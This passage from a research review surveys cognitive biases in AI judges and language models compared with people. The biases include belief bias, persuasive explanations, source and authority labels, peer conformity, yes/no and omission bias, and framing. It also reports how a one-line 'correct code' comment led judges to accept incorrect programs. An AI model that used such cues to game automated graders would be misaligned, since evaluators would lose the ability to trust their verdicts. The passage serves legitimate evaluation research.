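This is the effect of belief from the 1983 experiment (0.65 there) and the average bias score over valid and invalid arguments. We can't tell from it whether a model reasons worse. Rotello and Heit illustrate this with an experiment on abstract problems. They told one group of people that 85% of the arguments were valid and another group that 15% were. Treating the first group's answers as the "believable" condition gives accuracies of 74% and 44%, although none of the problems had believable content.

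Qwen3 and the students both had a belief bias, but the four acceptance rates show that they made different mistakes. The students mostly went wrong by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. When Qwen3 answered immediately, it accepted only 9% of those, but it rejected 39% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Its *d'* was about 3.3 for believable conclusions and 2.2 for unbelievable ones, a large difference in the opposite direction from the one in 1983.

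False premises may partly explain why models reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. A valid argument for a false conclusion needs at least one false premise, such as "all canines are cats", and a model may reject the argument because of that premise without considering whether the conclusion follows. This explanation seems less likely for the students, because those who reasoned from the premises to the conclusion accepted 70% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

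The scoring also assumes traditional logic, in which "all canines" implies that canines exist. Bertolazzi and colleagues count "some dogs are cats" as following from "all canines are cats" and "all canines are dogs". In modern logic, it follows only with another premise establishing that canines exist. A model that applies the modern standard would lose points on such arguments, but this shouldn't create a belief effect by itself, since the same forms appear with both believable and unbelievable conclusions.

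Belief bias was also the subject of a competition in 2026, SemEval Task 11, which asked systems to judge syllogisms in several languages. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), the combined score was

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A system with no content effect received its accuracy as its score. But the competition's measure of the content effect also included differences in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. So a system that was biased towards answering "valid", equally for believable and unbelievable conclusions, would also lose points.

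One entry, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), combined five model votes with Z3, a program that checks logical formulas. When the votes split three to two, Z3's result was used. This is a sensible use of a formal checker, but it won't help when belief bias makes four or five of the votes wrong, because those cases never reach Z3.

### Validity, truth and the judge's instructions

Suppose that two students submit these arguments:

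- Anna: All mammals live on land. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales live on land.
- Ben: All mammals breathe air. Whales breathe air. Therefore, whales are mammals.

Anna's argument is valid, but its first premise and its conclusion are false. Ben's premises and conclusion are all true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If we replace "whales" with "lizards", his premises are still true, but the conclusion becomes that lizards are mammals.

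The right grade depends on the question:

| Question for the judge | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Is the conclusion true? | Reject | Accept |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | Accept | Reject |
| Is the argument sound (valid, with true premises)? | Reject | Reject |

A judge has to use facts about whales to grade whether the conclusion is true. To grade soundness, it needs the same facts to check the premises, but not to check whether the conclusion follows from them. It shouldn't use them at all to grade validity, so its verdict should stay the same if someone replaces "whales" and "mammals" with made-up words.

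A judge that perfectly identified true conclusions, and graded on nothing else, would accept every argument with a true conclusion and reject the rest. On the four kinds of syllogism, its content effect would be 1, the highest possible value, and its logic effect would be 0. So a high content effect is evidence of bias only if the judge was clearly asked to assess validity. With a prompt like "Rate this argument from 1 to 10", it is unclear whether Anna or Ben should get the higher score.

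World knowledge can also be legitimate evidence about reasoning. Suppose a judge grades math solutions that all start from true premises. Half are correctly reasoned and always reach the right answer, while the flawed half reach it 20% of the time. A solution with the right answer then has a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83% chance of being correctly reasoned, and one with a wrong answer is certain to be flawed. A judge that can't follow every step should therefore take the answer into account. But a judge that relies on the answer alone will pass every flawed solution that reaches the right one, and those are the solutions that a check of the reasoning is supposed to catch.

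Evans and colleagues removed this kind of evidence by making half of the arguments with believable conclusions valid, and half of those with unbelievable conclusions valid too. They also told students to assume that the premises were true. Relying on believability to judge validity was therefore a mistake, because it gave no information about whether an argument was valid.

### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

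Judges often see an answer together with an explanation, which can make the answer more believable. This is the reverse of belief bias, where a believable conclusion makes an argument seem valid. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, using questions about images, such as which country on a chart had the second-lowest income. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 180 answers, 96 wrong and 84 correct, along with explanations of 80 to 100 words. Fourteen judges saw the image, the question and the answer, with or without an explanation, and said whether the answer was correct.

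Each explanation was a plain justification, the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had written while answering, or a rewrite using one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table shows the average rejection rates.

| | No explanation | Plain justification | Original reasoning | Persuasive rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

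Judges became more willing to accept both wrong and correct answers. The criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, while the average change in sensitivity was between 0.04 and 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Dube, Rotello and Heit described the same pattern for belief bias in people. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the newly accepted correct answers nearly offset the newly accepted wrong ones.

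The content of the explanation mattered more than its presence. A vague explanation that could have accompanied any answer made judges slightly stricter. An explanation borrowed from a different question made them much stricter, raising the rejection rate for correct answers by 30.7 percentage points, even though the prompt asked only about the final answer. Persuasive language made no difference on average, and across the 41 techniques, its persuasiveness did not correlate with how many wrong answers the judges accepted.

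These judges answered only 52% of the questions correctly themselves, and a judge that has trouble reading an image may reasonably rely on an explanation. Cai and colleagues therefore added 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges could answer 93% of these questions on their own, but persuasive explanations still made them reject fewer of the wrong answers (77%, down from 84%). This drop was about half as large as on the harder questions, so uncertainty may explain some of the effect but probably not all.

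The results also differed widely between judges. The eight open models rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when they saw an explanation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected them more often. Telling judges to be conservative about accepting answers helped on average, but the change in how often they rejected wrong answers ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B to a loss of 1 point for InternVL3.5 8B.

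This experiment varied the explanation and whether the answer was correct. It didn't vary whether the reasoning was valid separately from whether the answer was believable, and few studies of AI judges, if any, have done so. The syllogism tests come closest, since a model that classifies syllogisms as valid or invalid is a kind of accept-or-reject judge. But a syllogism has only two premises and a conclusion, while AI judges usually grade much longer answers by other models. Step-by-step reasoning might not remove the bias as completely when a judge has 40 steps to check and the final answer looks right.

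### Belief bias in human evaluators

Human judges are also prone to belief bias. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) studied people who evaluate methods for explaining a model's decisions. The participants read a question and a passage and tried to predict which words the model would choose as its answer. Some of them also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the model, according to one of two methods, gradients or integrated gradients. A good method should make the model's answer easier to predict.

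If a model is usually right, people can predict its answer by working out the right answer themselves. The experimenters therefore included a bad model, trained to pick the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. Without highlights, people predicted this model's answer only 16% of the time and instead chose the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, even though they saw the model's real answer after each question.

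People predicted 84% of the accurate model's answers using integrated gradients and 79% using gradients. For the bad model, gradients did better, with 69% against 58% for integrated gradients. An evaluation that used only the accurate model would have favored integrated gradients, partly because people could predict that model's answers from their own knowledge. A test set for AI judges has the same weakness if good reasoning always comes with a right answer and bad reasoning with a wrong one, because a judge could get a perfect score without reading the reasoning.

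## Authority and conformity experiments adapted to AI judges

A judge's prompt may also name an answer's author or include other people's opinions of the answer. These details are often good evidence, so a judge that responds to them isn't necessarily biased.

### Lines and shocks

In Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), groups of seven to nine male students took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Only one student in each group was a real subject, and he answered near the end. The others followed Asch's instructions, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, and people doing the task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. When the others were wrong, the 123 subjects accepted their answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of the subjects never did, while some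 did nearly every time.

In another series, Asch varied the number of opponents:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 31.2% |

A single opponent had almost no effect, three had almost the full effect, and more than that added little. Unanimity mattered much more than the size of the majority. When one other person gave the right answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. Errors still fell to 9% when that person instead chose a line that was further off than the majority's.

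*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) studied orders instead of opinions. Forty men came to Yale University believing they would take part in research on learning. An experimenter told each man to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The other man was an accomplice and received no shocks. If the subject objected, the experimenter gave up to four scripted replies in order, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on." All 40 subjects continued to 300 volts, when the accomplice pounded on the wall, and 26 went on to the maximum of 450. Psychology students who read a description of the experiment had predicted that about 1% of subjects would reach the maximum.

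Putting an expert's name on an answer resembles this only loosely, because nobody orders the judge to do anything. Asch mentions older experiments that come closer, in which people rated a literary passage higher or lower depending on who had supposedly written it. He was suspicious of how easily these experiments succeeded, and wondered whether the subjects were giving the answers they thought the experimenter wanted. A language model could do the same, since a prompt that mentions an author for no apparent reason may suggest that the author matters.

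### Information and pressure

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two reasons people go along with a group. Under informational influence, a person accepts someone else's answer as evidence about reality. Under normative influence, a person conforms to what others expect of them. Asch's interviews contain examples of both. Some subjects concluded that the group must be right, and others tried to hide what they took to be a defect in themselves.

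Deutsch and Gerard repeated the line experiment with changes meant to affect only social pressure. Over 24 trials with a wrong majority, subjects who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.1 errors in the majority's direction. Subjects who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons made 5.9. A third set, also behind partitions, heard that the most accurate groups would win theater tickets and made 12.5. They had no better reason to trust the other answers than the second set did, so the extra errors probably came from a feeling of obligation, which 7 of the 15 mentioned afterwards. When subjects behind partitions first wrote their own answers on paper, errors fell to about 1.4.

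Very little of the social pressure in Asch's experiments exists in a prompt. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, point out that a language model has no group to belong to, no reputation to protect and nothing to lose by disagreeing. So a model can behave like Asch's subjects for different reasons. If a list of other people's answers changes its verdict, it may be using them as evidence, copying an answer that appears several times in the prompt, or repeating a habit from training. Soffer and colleagues think such habits most likely come from the training text, which contains many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders.

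### The same answers with different labels

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested how source labels affect AI judges by swapping the labels between two texts. They used 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. The judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, read a sentence about the source of each text, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author," then picked the better text and gave a brief reason.

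The verdict shift rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the first text under one arrangement of labels, minus the share after the labels were swapped. For example, GPT-4o picked the first explanation in 62% of pairs when that explanation was labeled "expert" and the other "unknown source", but in 44% when the labels were swapped, a shift of 18 percentage points. The table shows the shifts for the other labels, in percentage points.

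| Judge and material | Human over unknown | Human over language model | Language model over unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, stories | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 6 | 22 | 5 |

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges rank sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. Many of the individual shifts could easily be due to chance. If four verdicts out of 100 changed, for example, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight by chance alone. The fact that all 12 shifts in the table fit the order is stronger evidence. The top of the ranking is less certain, because the "expert" label was tested only with GPT-4o, on explanations, against "unknown".

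The sources also don't seem to lie on a single scale. If they did, Gemini's preference for human over unknown stories would be about 27 points, the sum of its other two preferences, but it was 6. A label's effect may depend on what it is compared with. For instance, the "human" label might have little effect when the alternative is "unknown source" but a large one when it is "language model".

The labels changed some of the verdicts, but none of the judges' explanations mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead. A developer who reads a judge's explanations to check for authority bias could therefore miss it. However, the required format put the verdict before the reason, so the judge chose before explaining. Judges' explanations do sometimes mention deference, as one did in Brown and colleagues' experiment with false expert notes.

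Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale used a much larger set of texts in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (2025). Four models rated how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The study attributed the same statements to another language model or to people of different nationalities. When no source was given, the models' ratings were very similar. All four agreed less with statements attributed to Chinese people, and the drop was especially large for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. This is harder to defend than trust in an expert, because an author's nationality is weak evidence of whether a statement is right.

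### Comments in code

A label can also be part of the work a judge is grading. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, added one-line comments to programs from a coding contest. Comments don't affect what a program does. The study used 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five programming languages. The judges reasoned about each program before deciding whether it was correct.

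One set of comments named an expert as the author and another named a beginner. A third comment just read "correct code". The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of programs each judge accepted, averaged over the five languages. The first number in each cell is for correct programs and the second for incorrect ones.

| Judge | Expert author | Beginner author | "Correct code" |
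|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.3 / +2.1 | −5.2 / −6.3 | +6.3 / +11.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.6 / +0.9 | −14.3 / −5.2 | +11.1 / +8.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.2 / +0.3 | −3.0 / −4.0 | +8.4 / +9.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.8 / −0.2 | −12.4 / −6.2 | +16.2 / +16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −2.1 / −1.1 | −1.5 / −0.8 | +26.8 / +22.5 |

The expert comments had almost no effect, and for two of the judges the small changes were the opposite of what authority bias would produce. This is surprising because all ten versions also vouched for the code, for example by stating that it "guarantees a correct solution". The two words "correct code" were far more persuasive. Perhaps the judges treated the longer comments as boasting and the short one as a note from someone who had checked the program, but the experiment can't confirm this.

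Most of the beginner comments also warned of mistakes, so they mixed two messages. Their larger effect may be partly reasonable. A programmer's claim to be a beginner is more believable than a claim to be an expert, because programmers have little to gain by calling themselves beginners.

The comments mostly changed the judges' thresholds. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the "correct code" comment moved the criterion *c* from about 0.20 to −0.30, while sensitivity *d'* stayed at about 1.2. The beginner comments moved *c* to about 0.49 and *d'* only to about 1.16.

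Moon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases and use them to evaluate the Python programs. This nearly removed the effect of the beginner comments, but the comment "correct code" still raised acceptance by 8.1 points for correct programs and 6.7 points for incorrect ones. Average accuracy without any comment fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

### Group size and dissent

Most tests of conformity in judges use a majority of a fixed size, like the made-up majority opinions in the benchmark CoBBLEr. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) varied the size, as Asch did. They gave six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, ten sentences with a missing word. Each model filled each blank 100 times to show which words it tended to use. It then answered multiple-choice questions about pairs of words,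 first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

When both words were among a model's own common answers, one participant choosing the less popular word raised the share of choices for it by 22 percentage points, and ten participants raised it by 49. Nearly all of the increase came by the fifth participant. People's conformity levels off too, but a single opponent had only about a tenth of the full effect on Asch's subjects, while a single participant had almost half of the full effect on the models. Individual results could be less regular. In one sentence, GPT-6 Sol never chose "anxiety" over "dread" on its own. It chose "anxiety" 22% of the time after one participant did, 66% after two, 96% after five and 68% after ten.

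The models were much harder to move towards a bad answer. With ten participants, the average shift was 30 points for a new word that meant nearly the same as the model's favorite, and 0 for a word with a very different meaning. The second case is closest to Asch's experiment, where the majority was plainly wrong about the lengths of lines. Some of his subjects gave in even when the lines differed by seven inches. In the other cases, it isn't clear that the models made a mistake. A sentence can often take either "isolation" or "loneliness", and someone who wants the most fitting word has good reason to care which one other people chose.

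In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), Mehdizadeh and Hilbert varied the share of simulated peers who disagreed with a model's opinion. Conformity followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then rising sharply around a threshold and leveling off. The threshold varied widely between models. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini did so when only a minority disagreed. Testing a judge against a unanimous group therefore doesn't show how it would react to a divided one.

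Soffer and colleagues tested Asch's other main finding, the effect of a single ally. Twelve open models answered questions on nine tasks after seeing the answers of seven peers. The experimenters counted only questions that a model got right on its own. When the peers had no group labels, the models adopted a unanimous wrong answer 13.3% of the time on average. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, had a rate of 40.8%, and the average without it is about 10.8%. The experimenters then labeled each peer as a member of the model's own group or another group. The groups were AI and human, two model families, or "Blue" and "Green". In some conditions, one of the seven peers acted as an ally by giving the right answer.

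| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from own group | Ally from other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally who gave the correct answer made almost no difference if it came from the same group as the majority. An ally from the other group strengthened whatever effect the majority's label already had, so models became more likely to follow their own group's wrong answer when an outsider answered correctly. Asking the models to reason first cut conformity to an unlabeled majority from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the labels' effects.

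The lack of an ally effect makes sense if the models respond to information and feel no pressure, since six answers against one are only slightly weaker evidence than seven against none. Asch's human subjects made about as many errors against four opponents as against seven, which suggests that an ally didn't help them so much by reducing the number of opponents. The ally probably helped because they were no longer alone. But information can't explain why a correct answer from an outsider would backfire, or why the words "Blue" and "Green" would matter.

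Other experiments on allies had conflicting results. According to Soffer and colleagues, one found that even a few correct peers reduced conformity on visual tasks, another found that a single correct ally increased it in most models, and a third found that a peer with a different wrong answer reduced it. In their own experiment, models followed a wrong AI majority 17.4% of the time and a wrong human majority 11.8% of the time, which seems to conflict with the label-swap study. But these models had just read that they were AI assistants, and they were choosing whom to agree with, not whose writing was better. A preference for human sources in one task evidently doesn't carry over to every other task.

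### When deference is an error

If a source's reliability is known, Bayes' rule gives the amount by which it should move a judge. Suppose that a judge has read two answers and thinks there is a 40% chance that A is the better one. It then learns that an expert prefers A, and that this expert picks the better answer 80% of the time, whichever one it is. The odds that A is better should increase by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4:

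(0.4 / 0.6) × 4 ≈ 2.67

This is a probability of about 73%, so the judge should change its verdict from B to A. A test that counts every changed verdict as authority bias would wrongly count this one. If the judge instead moves from 40% to 85%, 33 of the 45 points are justified and the other 12 are bias. This multiplies the odds by 8.5, which would be right for an expert who is 89% accurate.

The same reasoning works for a judge that gives only verdicts, if the experimenter can estimate how confident the judge is when the label is absent. With this expert, the judge should switch to A whenever it originally gave A more than a 20% chance. Suppose the label changes 30 verdicts out of 100, and the judge had given A more than 20% in 22 of those cases. The bias score is 0.30, but only 8 of the changes are errors. This count assumes that the judge's original probabilities were accurate and that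 its mistakes are independent of the expert's. If the same confident writing style tends to fool both, the expert's opinion deserves less weight.

A judge with strong evidence of its own should become only slightly less confident when an expert disagrees. In the database task from Brown and colleagues, the judge was 99% confident that the work was complete before it saw the false note. Disagreement from an expert who is right 80% of the time should have lowered that confidence to about 96%. Failing the work would have been justified only if the expert was right more than 99% of the time.

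If the members of a group judge independently, their factors multiply. Suppose that a judge gives an answer a 10% chance of being right, and that each peer who endorses it is right 60% of the time. Each endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the probability should rise to 14% with one peer, 46% with five and 87% with ten. The models in the sentence experiment hardly changed between five and ten peers, which doesn't fit this calculation. Such a small change would be sensible, though, if the peers had copied each other or were all instances of one model, because the later answers would then add almost nothing.

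By this standard, even Asch's subjects had a case for deferring. If a subject knows that people get these lines right 99% of the time, two honest and independent people who both disagree with him should outweigh his own judgment, with odds of 99 to 1 in their favor. Deutsch and Gerard also saw unanimous agreement as strong evidence here. Subjects who gave in were wrong because the others were lying, which they had no way of knowing.

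The source of a label therefore matters. Marioriyad and colleagues put their labels in the judge's instructions, where there is some reason to trust them. But anyone who writes a program can easily add the comment "correct code" to it, so a judge should give the comment almost no weight. That makes the 22.5-point increase in Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance of incorrect programs much better evidence of bias than GPT-4o's preference for experts.

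None of these experiments told the judge how reliable the source was, so they can't separate justified deference from excessive deference. An experimenter could do this by stating in one prompt that the expert is right 60% of the time and in another that the figure is 90%. An ideal judge's log-odds would differ by ln(9/1.5), or about 1.79, between the two. Laubrock's experiment with stated percentages of AI-written texts used the same logic, and most of the assistant models in it shifted too far. Stating an expert's reliability may therefore not be enough to make a judge defer by the right amount.

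## Humans and models tested on the same material

Asch's subjects compared the lengths of lines, while the models in the newer conformity experiments answered questions or filled in missing words. These results therefore can't show whether models conform more than people do. A fairer comparison gives both groups the same items with the same manipulation, then subtracts one group's shift from the other's:

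extra shift = (model with cue − model without cue) − (people with cue − people without cue)

Subtracting people's shift from the model's removes general differences between them. In an invented example, a fake citation raises the share of answers that people accept from 60% to 70%, and the share that a model accepts from 85% to 95%. The model is more lenient, but both shifts are 10 percentage points, so the extra shift is 0. The starting rates still affect the comparison, because in signal detection terms the model's threshold moved by 0.61 standard deviations and people's by 0.27.

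### Repeated answers and individual items

Asking one model the same question 1,000 times is more like asking one person 1,000 times than like asking 1,000 people. The answers give a precise estimate of how that model responds to that question, but no information about other models or other questions.

If a study tests *n* items and runs the model *m* times on each, the standard error of the average shift is about

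√(*s*² / *n* + *r*² / (*n* × *m*))

where *s* is the standard deviation of the true shift between items and *r* is the noise in a single run. Extra runs reduce only the second part. With 18 items and an *s* of 0.30, the standard error can't fall below 0.07, so the 95% interval is at least ±0.14 even after a million runs. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, made 1.35 million calls to ten recent models, but calculated the uncertainty by resampling the moral dilemmas, of which there were at most 18 in any comparison. In Huang's words, the calls "buy stable cell estimates, not degrees of freedom".

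A sample of people supports conclusions about people in general because each respondent is a different person. The equivalent for models would be a sample of different models, and even these aren't independent, since developers train them on much of the same text. The same average can also mean different things for people and for a model. If people give a biased answer 30% of the time, perhaps 30% of them always give it and the others never do, whereas a single model with a 30% rate on one question gives different answers when asked it repeatedly.

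People and a model can also have the same average error rate but make mistakes on different questions. If people get the first three of ten questions wrong and the model gets the last three wrong, both have an error rate of 30% but no mistakes in common. Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3's mistakes on the textbook problems partly matched people's. It made the same mistakes as people on the Linda problem and on a question about birth statistics in a small and a large hospital, but in the cab problem it took into account the base rate, which people often ignore.

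### Action, inaction and the word "no"

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with three groups of people. The first was a representative sample of 285 Americans, who answered 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes 13 of these as moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and 9 as choices between self-interest and the good of a group. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

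In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they more often preferred doing nothing to acting. They were also more altruistic than people in the group problems. A second study, with 474 people, found the omission bias again. It also found that most of the models tended to answer "no", a bias people did not share. A third, with 491 people, found both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum.

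Omission bias, a preference for inaction, is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no". A model that answers "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to help your roommate?" may have either preference. Asking "Do you stay in the meeting?" separates the two, because "no" now means acting. If a model chooses to leave 30% of the time under the first question and 60% under the second, the gap of 30 percentage points measures its preference for "no", and the average of 45% measures its preference for leaving with that effect removed. To test whether the remaining preference is about inaction, the experimenter also has to change which option requires action, for instance by seating the roommate next to the model before the meeting starts.

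404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two wordings, while the gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. The models' shift towards "no" was therefore 5 to 29 points larger than people's if people also leaned towards "no", or 14 to 38 points larger if people leaned towards "yes". Braun also reported a lean towards "no" on English legal questions, but without a human comparison group.

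People and models differed more in their preference for inaction. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, a shift of roughly 49 points. Whether this preference is an error depends on one's moral views, since many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. It is harder to defend giving opposite advice because the question was reversed.

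A small gap between the two wordings doesn't prove that a model is consistent. Huang separated the effect of the word "yes" or "no" from the effect of which option came first, and used neutral labels such as A and B to detect a third tendency, a preference for the affirmative verdict whatever its label or position. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a gap of −0.91, so it nearly always said "no", whether it was asked if it approved or if it opposed. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the order of the options for −0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna had a gap of only −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, but its preference for the affirmative verdict was +0.42. Someone who measured only the yes/no gap might conclude that this model was as consistent as people.

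Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The models broadly shared people's preferences, such as saving more lives, but tended to make more uncompromising choices. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the way the options were presented had distorted earlier results on models' moral judgments. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected the answers. Giving people and models the same dilemmas therefore isn't enough for a fair comparison if the labels and their order affect only the models.

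### Good and bad news in product reviews

Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, built a dataset called WildFrame from 1,000 sentences in Amazon reviews, half clearly positive and half clearly negative. GPT-4 extended each sentence with a clause of the opposite sentiment, as in "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends on the way". Five people labeled each new sentence as positive or negative overall, and eleven models did the same task. Each sentence's human score was the number of people, from 0 to 5, whose label matched the sentiment of the added clause.

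All eleven models' answers correlated with the human scores, with coefficients of at least 0.52. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the lowest correlations. Larger models generally had higher ones, though GPT-5 mini was only about level with several small open models. People and all the models except GPT-4o were also more easily swayed when the added clause was positive than when it was negative.

A correlation is useful here because it reflects which sentences changed people's minds, which an overall average would miss. A coefficient of 0.52 isn't especially high, since the human scores then account for about 27% of the variation in a model's answers. With only five labels per sentence, though, chance differences between raters would keep the correlation below 1 even for a model that matched people perfectly. The correlation also doesn't show whether the effects are equally large. A model that switched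 sides twice as often as people could still have a high correlation if it switched mostly on the same sentences.

Lior and colleagues define framing broadly enough to include new information. Losing all one's friends is a real harm, so someone who changes their label after reading about it hasn't necessarily made a mistake. In the disease problem, by contrast, both descriptions contained the same facts. WildFrame is therefore a better test of whether models weigh good and bad news as people do than of whether they share a bias.

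Crowd workers in such a comparison may use language models to do the work, so Lior and colleagues had eight graduate students label 160 sentences without using one. The students agreed with the models slightly more often than with other people, and all but one of the crowd workers were closer to the human consensus than the students were. These results make it unlikely that copying from models was widespread among the crowd workers. The models' labels also varied less than people's (a variance of 0.108 against 0.137), which is another reason not to treat eleven models as eleven independent respondents.

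### Arguments for and against an answer

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how arguments change judgments of plausibility. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from two common-sense benchmarks, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, and kept the correct answer and one random wrong answer to each. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is "bedroom". GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer. People and models then rated the answers from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely").

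The study collected 3,000 new ratings from people, five per answer in each of three conditions (with an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both). Another 1,000 human ratings, made without arguments, came from an earlier study. Seventeen models rated each answer once in all four conditions, for a total of 13,600 ratings. The table shows the average change from the rating without an argument. The first number in each cell is for Social IQa and the second for CommonsenseQA.

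| Argument | Answer | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | Correct | −0.26 / −0.44 | +0.26 / +0.25 | +0.42 / +0.31 |
| For | Wrong | +0.47 / +0.45 | +0.88 / +1.03 | +0.82 / +0.92 |
| Against | Correct | −1.39 / −1.08 | −1.70 / −1.74 | −1.09 / −1.21 |
| Against | Wrong | −0.49 / −0.45 | −0.74 / −0.76 | −0.45 / −0.47 |
| Both | Correct | −0.75 / −0.65 | −0.60 / −0.54 | −0.32 / −0.36 |
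| Both | Wrong | +0.05 / −0.17 | +0.16 / +0.25 | +0.22 / +0.30 |

Arguments for a correct answer made people rate it lower and models rate it higher. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect others to say no more than they need to, so an argument that something obvious is "plausible" may make them doubt that it is obvious. Without an argument, people's ratings of the correct answers averaged 4.10 and 4.35 on the two benchmarks, and the OpenAI models' ratings averaged 3.99 and 4.30. Different starting points therefore don't explain the opposite reactions, at least for the OpenAI models.

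On CommonsenseQA, arguments in favor lowered people's ratings of correct answers by 0.44 and raised their ratings of wrong ones by 0.45, so the average rating changed by 0.0.

The human result depends on ratings from the earlier study. If people in the new study avoided the ends of the scale more than those in the earlier one, correct answers would lose points and wrong answers would gain some, regardless of the arguments. This can't explain why arguments against a wrong answer lowered its already low rating further, but it could account for part of the drop for correct answers.

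Comparing arguments for an answer directly with arguments against it avoids the problem, because all of these ratings come from the new study. People's ratings differed by 0.63 to 1.12 points, depending on the benchmark and on whether the answer was correct. The difference was 1.62 to 1.99 points for the OpenAI models and 1.27 to 1.52 for the others. The models therefore responded to the same arguments in the same direction as people, but more strongly. GPT-4o, one of the OpenAI models, wrote the arguments, which may have made them more persuasive to that group, but the other models also responded more strongly than people.

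### Linda again, and an early comparison of judges

On problems like the Linda problem, GPT-5 reportedly makes the conjunction error 18.8% of the time, compared with 58.5% for people. But the human rate depends a lot on the conditions. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) cites an experiment in which it fell from 58% to 33% after a change to the task. Some people may also take "probability" or "and" to mean something other than what the experimenter intended.

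The model's low rate may be partly due to memory. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, answered an altered version of the Linda problem with the solution to the original. People can rely on memory too, but presumably few participants have read about the problem as often as a language model has.

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which introduced CoBBLEr, includes an early comparison of models and people on a judging task. Models and six crowd workers ranked the outputs of 13 models. The researchers measured how similar the rankings were on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top places. The average was 0.44 between models and people and 0.54 between two people. The 0.54 between people is a more realistic ceiling for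 the models than a perfect score of 1. Even the two people who agreed least scored 0.466, which is above the average between models and people.

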